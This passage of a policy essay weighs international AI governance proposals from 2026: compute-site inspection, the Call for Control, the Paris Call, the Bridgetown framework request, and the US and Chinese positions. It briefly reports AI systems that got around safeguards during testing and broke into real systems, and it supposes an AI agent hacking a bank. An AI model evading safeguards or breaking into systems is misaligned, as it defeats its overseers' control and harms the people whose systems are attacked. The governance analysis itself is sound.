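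The strongest argument for inspection is that the most capable models still need large sites. Few organisations can train one, and offering it to millions of people takes many chips. If inspectors covered those sites and developers kept the weights in a few secure places, the most dangerous new abilities would first appear where someone could supervise them. Software makers and hospitals would have time to prepare before similar models became widely available.

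This is a strong argument for inspecting large sites, but the extra time may be short. In late 2025 open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A gang needs only a model that is good enough to break into a hospital. Once such a model is available to download, inspecting the sites where companies train better ones will not stop the gang.

### A gang, a security service and a laboratory

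Verification would help most in the criminal case, if the gang used a hosted model. The company hosting the model already monitors its customers, and inspectors could confirm that it does so properly. After an attack, a tamper-evident log would give police reliable evidence, and identity checks might lead them to the people behind the account. If the gang used an open-weight model on its own server, police would have to rely on ordinary detective work.

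In the surveillance case, the government would have to let outsiders check its security service's computers. It could refuse, or fail to declare the 30 servers. If it used a hosted model instead, the company hosting it might notice the misuse. OpenAI has disrupted surveillance-related misuse in a case it called Operation Peer Review, though *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* finds little public detail on whether OpenAI's filters helped. A company can also keep some control by offering its model to governments only through the cloud, under a contract that bans mass surveillance, but the government could then switch to an open-weight model.

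A whistleblower might have a better chance of exposing the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed American and British mass surveillance in 2013. His disclosures led to the complaints that the European Court of Human Rights decided in *Big Brother Watch*.

The use of AI to develop biological weapons is the hardest case to verify. Inspectors might catch a state training its own frontier model at a large known site, but a laboratory that used an existing model would need only a few servers. Even if inspectors found the servers, staff could have wiped the records. The laboratory would still have to grow and test the pathogen, so inspectors might learn more from its equipment, animals and supplies than from its computers. However, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

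## Which new international bodies are proposed, and who opposes them?

Any system for inspecting AI would need an organisation to run it. Researchers published detailed designs for one in 2023, and heads of government began asking for one in autumn 2026. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposes the idea. The texts governments have signed so far deal much more with how companies build and test models than with how people use them.

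### Designs from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies that could coexist. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would establish what experts agree on about the technology's risks and benefits, much as the UN's scientific panel now does. Another, an AI Safety Project, would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Neither body would make rules, but governments could base rules on their work.

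A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that have little of it. It could limit the use of its own systems as a company does, by turning customers away and closing accounts. But its purpose would be to spread access, which Ho and colleagues accept could also spread dangerous abilities.

The Advanced AI Governance Organisation comes closest to a regulator. It would set international standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The standards would have to require companies to check who their customers are and warn the victims of an attack in order to govern use. If they only required developers to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents before release, they would govern development.

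*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing such standards through an International AI Organization. It would certify countries rather than companies, much as aviation auditors assess how each government supervises its airlines. If a country let its AI companies sell powerful models without checking buyers' identities, the organisation would refuse to certify it. Its trading partners would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and could also stop selling it advanced chips. A carmaker that uses AI in its designs might lose foreign customers, so exporters outside the AI industry would also have a reason to press the government for better rules.

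This design could limit how AI is used, because the standards could cover how companies supervise their customers. It also leaves the detailed work to national regulators, who already have jurisdiction over those companies. But a customs officer cannot tell from inspecting a car which model helped design it, so an import ban would depend heavily on manufacturers' own records. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude military laboratories and probably intelligence agencies.

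### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. It had 22 signatories that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. The call stayed open to others, and by November it reportedly had the support of 32 states and the Commission.

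The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about a page long and makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
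- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The leaders were responding to a loss of control, in which AI systems got around safeguards during testing and broke into real systems. They do not use the word "misuse", and their only statement about use is that people must develop and use AI in line with international law. Testing before release would still help a little against misuse, though it cannot reveal what customers do with a model.

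The request for "mandatory" testing is oddly addressed, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The signatories could start by requiring it in their own countries.

The signatories' proposed institution would revive the work on risk thresholds that the summits dropped after Seoul, but if a new model crossed a threshold, the institution could only call a meeting. The signatories propose no penalties and do not suggest what the governments at that meeting should do. They ask other governments to "explore" the idea, so nobody has promised to create the institution or obey it.

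### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted talks on AI safety with about 50 participants, many of them by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At the end, some participants signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies as signatories the next day. The states were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, all of which except France had already signed the Call for Control. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Neither the United States nor China had signed. Two weeks later, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.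 The Paris Call is open to new signatories, which could explain the difference.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) groups its commitments under evaluation, information and responsibility. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), evaluators will pay particular attention to loss of control and to malicious uses, especially in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection.

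They also agreed to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cybersecurity incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to explain their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, strengthen internal oversight and build ways to shut their models down. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

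The Paris Call therefore does more about misuse than the Call for Control. In the criminal case, the early warnings could give a company that notices an attack a way to alert people in the hospital's country, which the Seoul commitments lacked. Liability could matter even more, because it would give the company a financial reason to look for the gang.

So far these are only promises. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. A shutdown mechanism helps only if the company is willing to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, a few months after reviewers found that they had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

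### Bridgetown and a deadline of one year

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework at a Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the United Nations held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year, with independent oversight.

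*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News article on allAfrica, lists what the framework should include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise take part. The list does not mention misuse separately. Guterres did warn that AI is amplifying cyberattacks, but Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes oversight mainly as a way for humanity to keep control of AI.

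Secretary-General Guterres can ask governments to negotiate but cannot make them. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the global South, a request that mostly concerns access to AI rather than safety.

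| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown framework request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Support | 22 leaders at launch; reportedly 32 states and the European Commission by November | 6 states and 10 companies by 10 November; 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November, according to Macron | A request by the UN secretary-general |
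| Main aim | An international institution for standards and verification | Common evaluations, incident warnings and clearer liability | A risk framework within a year |
| Covers misuse? | Indirectly, through testing | Yes, in evaluations and incident warnings | Indirectly, through testing and safeguards |
| Binding? | No | No | No |

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supported the most concrete idea in Bridgetown. When asked, she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and said it "has to be a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

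Mottley's demand for a switch is reasonable after the American order to Anthropic in June. She wants the customer's government to have a similar power. That power would help if a model that Barbadian banks rely on began to misbehave. It would do very little against the gang, because the gang could keep using the model from another country while the hospital in Barbados lost a tool for defending itself.

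### The Security Council meeting

The UN Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September, between the Call for Control and the Paris Call. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get, which would make AI a matter of international security and so the Council's business.

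Yoshua Bengio warned the UN Security Council about AI that acts independently of human control and said no country could contain this danger alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to cooperate on managing the risks and said no single actor should dominate AI. In *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, Swartz (2026) describes them as asking governments to step in because corporate self-regulation is not enough.

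Amodei also proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This request came closest to a rule on misuse, but the Biological Weapons Convention and resolution 1540 already forbid much of what it would cover. A new ban would add most if it also required AI companies to take steps such as screening requests about dangerous pathogens and reporting suspicious customers. Governments might accept it fairly easily, since nearly all of them already say they have no biological weapons. But the existing rules lack a way to catch laboratories that develop these weapons, and a second prohibition would not provide one.

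### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States would not accept a "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly to say "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in September 2025, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

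His main argument is that American representatives will legislate for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. He thinks safety and prosperity will come from independent nations and responsible companies, not from "a global regulator".

He also argued that the United States is already dealing with the risks. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said the government has worked with developers on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws, and clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses. He therefore sees rapid progress as no reason to pause or to create new global structures.

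U.S. officials also object on grounds of growth and competition. Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth", mocked warnings that AI could kill everyone, and said the United States was winning a race with China "by a lot". If the United States is ahead, an international limit could set it back more than any other country.

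The administration also distrusts the forums where governments would negotiate. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* cites the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which said that international bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas" at odds with American values and that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly influences them. The administration would rather spread American rules by exporting American technology, since countries that build on American chips and models will tend to adopt the standards that come with them.

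Some of these reasons are good. Voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad AI law but have no such control over an international agency. Repressive governments would also have a say in a UN body's definition of misuse. And national police and regulators do most of the work under any arrangement that might stop the gang.

But the argument about national laws assumes that each country's choices mostly affect its own people, whereas AI companies sell their models worldwide. The June order to Anthropic affected customers in countries that had no say in it. If American companies supervise their customers badly, a hospital in Kenya may be harmed, and Kenya's parliament cannot fix that by legislating for Kenyans. The American alternative, exporting technology, would not fix it either, because it would make other countries more dependent on decisions in Washington.

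### What China wants

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position at the Security Council. According to RTTNews' *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026), he criticised "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their lead through monopoly, called for more open-source AI, and said technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

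In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. It would promote cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and coordinate governance and standards. Much of this resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative in Ho and colleagues' paper. The proposal included no inspectors and no penalty for a government that misuses AI.

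China's support for global governance commits it to little while the United States blocks any strict version. Beijing has not had to say whether it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre. It also has commercial reasons to favour open models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. Poorer countries gain a great deal from these models, as Fu suggested, but spreading them makes the oversight he also asked for harder to achieve, at least for misuse.

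### The incident channel and the G20

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a smaller arrangement on 25 September. The United States and China would open a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's own statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned to hold their next exchange by November. The Center on International Cooperation describes the arrangement as a narrow deal.

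A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a criminal gang in China used an AI model to shut down American hospitals, officials in Washington might suspect the Chinese government. Beijing could use the channel to deny involvement and make the denial more believable by arresting the gang, but the channel wouldn't oblige it to make arrests. If the attackers worked for the Chinese state, as Anthropic believes the Claude Code spies did, the channel would mainly give Washington an official way to complain.

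The deal shows that the Trump administration objects to being governed by others but will talk about AI risks when it keeps control of the outcome. Bessent's presence at the Paris talks fits this pattern.

The G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, may offer another forum in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the forefront of the group's discussions and plans to draw on the UK AI Security Institute's expertise to advance international standards. The G20 cannot bind its members, and it usually acts by consensus, so the United States could block a text it disliked.

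Still, G20 leaders have given weaker bodies useful backing before. In 2009 they asked the Financial Action Task Force to name high-risk countries publicly, and it began publishing its current lists the following year. A modest request that clearly benefits every member, such as a shared standard for reporting AI-assisted attacks, would have a better chance than a new agency.

### Would a treaty come too late?

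AlgorithmWatch, which campaigned against the exemptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention, objects that a new treaty would take years while governments leave existing law unused. The convention's record supports this criticism, since only the EU has ratified it in more than two years. Governments already have criminal law, the Budapest Convention and, in Europe, the AI Act, but they have few officials who could enforce them. Sending AI specialists to a long negotiation would leave fewer to question companies.

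This objection is close to decisive in the criminal case, because the gang is already breaking the law and faster police cooperation would help the hospital sooner than a new institution would. The objection is much weaker in the two state cases. No existing law lets outsiders inspect a laboratory suspected of using AI to develop a biological weapon, and the AI Act does not cover a security service's own system, so better enforcement alone would not address either case.

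New international bodies can be set up fairly quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency started work in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but that proposal had the backing of the United States.

### Could a global body become too powerful?

A body strong enough to control AI everywhere could itself become a danger. Its staff might read private requests or know the security weaknesses of every major developer. A country that gained control of its leadership could use its inspectors to hold back rivals or find dissidents abroad. The risk would be greatest if the body also owned the most capable models, because whoever ran it would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a route to seizing power.

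Guterres made a broader point in Bridgetown that can serve as a reply. He said power is already moving from governments to a small number of companies and people. Refusing to create a global body would leave that concentration in place, and the public has even less say over a private company than over a UN agency.

The proposed bodies differ greatly in the access they need. Trager and colleagues propose a body that certifies governments. It would need access to a country's laws and to evidence that regulators enforce them, but it would not need to hold any models or read anyone's requests. It would know less about individual attacks than a body that did, but it would also be far less useful to a dictator. The institution in the Call for Control could be either kind, because the signatories have not explained what "enable verification" means.

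### Rules without the United States and China

Perhaps the most serious practical objection to the autumn proposals is that the governments most willing to accept limits host few frontier developers. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral, but a treaty among the original signatories of both calls would leave out the governments with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's leading companies.

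In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. A country that does not control a developer may still control access to customers the developer wants. The EU's AI Act already uses market access this way, and Trager and colleagues' import ban would put the same kind of pressure on governments.

As Macron described it, the condition would be too easy to meet. Ten companies had signed the principles within a day, without any need for the threat. To limit misuse, governments would have to make access depend on conduct they could check, such as whether a company verifies its customers, reports attacks and preserves records for the police. They would also need to apply the condition together, because Google would find it much harder to give up the EU, Canada and Japan at once than to ignore Barbados.

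The greater difficulty is that governments might not carry out the threat. Shutting out the best American models would hurt their own businesses and hospitals, and the US government could retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A large group of countries could withstand that pressure better than one, but some members would be tempted to make a separate deal with the United States.

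Conditions on market access might therefore work for moderate demands that companies can meet cheaply, especially those they have already accepted in Paris. They would do little about a gang that downloads an open-weight model, because the developer may sell nothing in the countries that impose the conditions. They also would not help against a government that uses AI to surveil its own citizens, because that government decides which products its agencies can buy.
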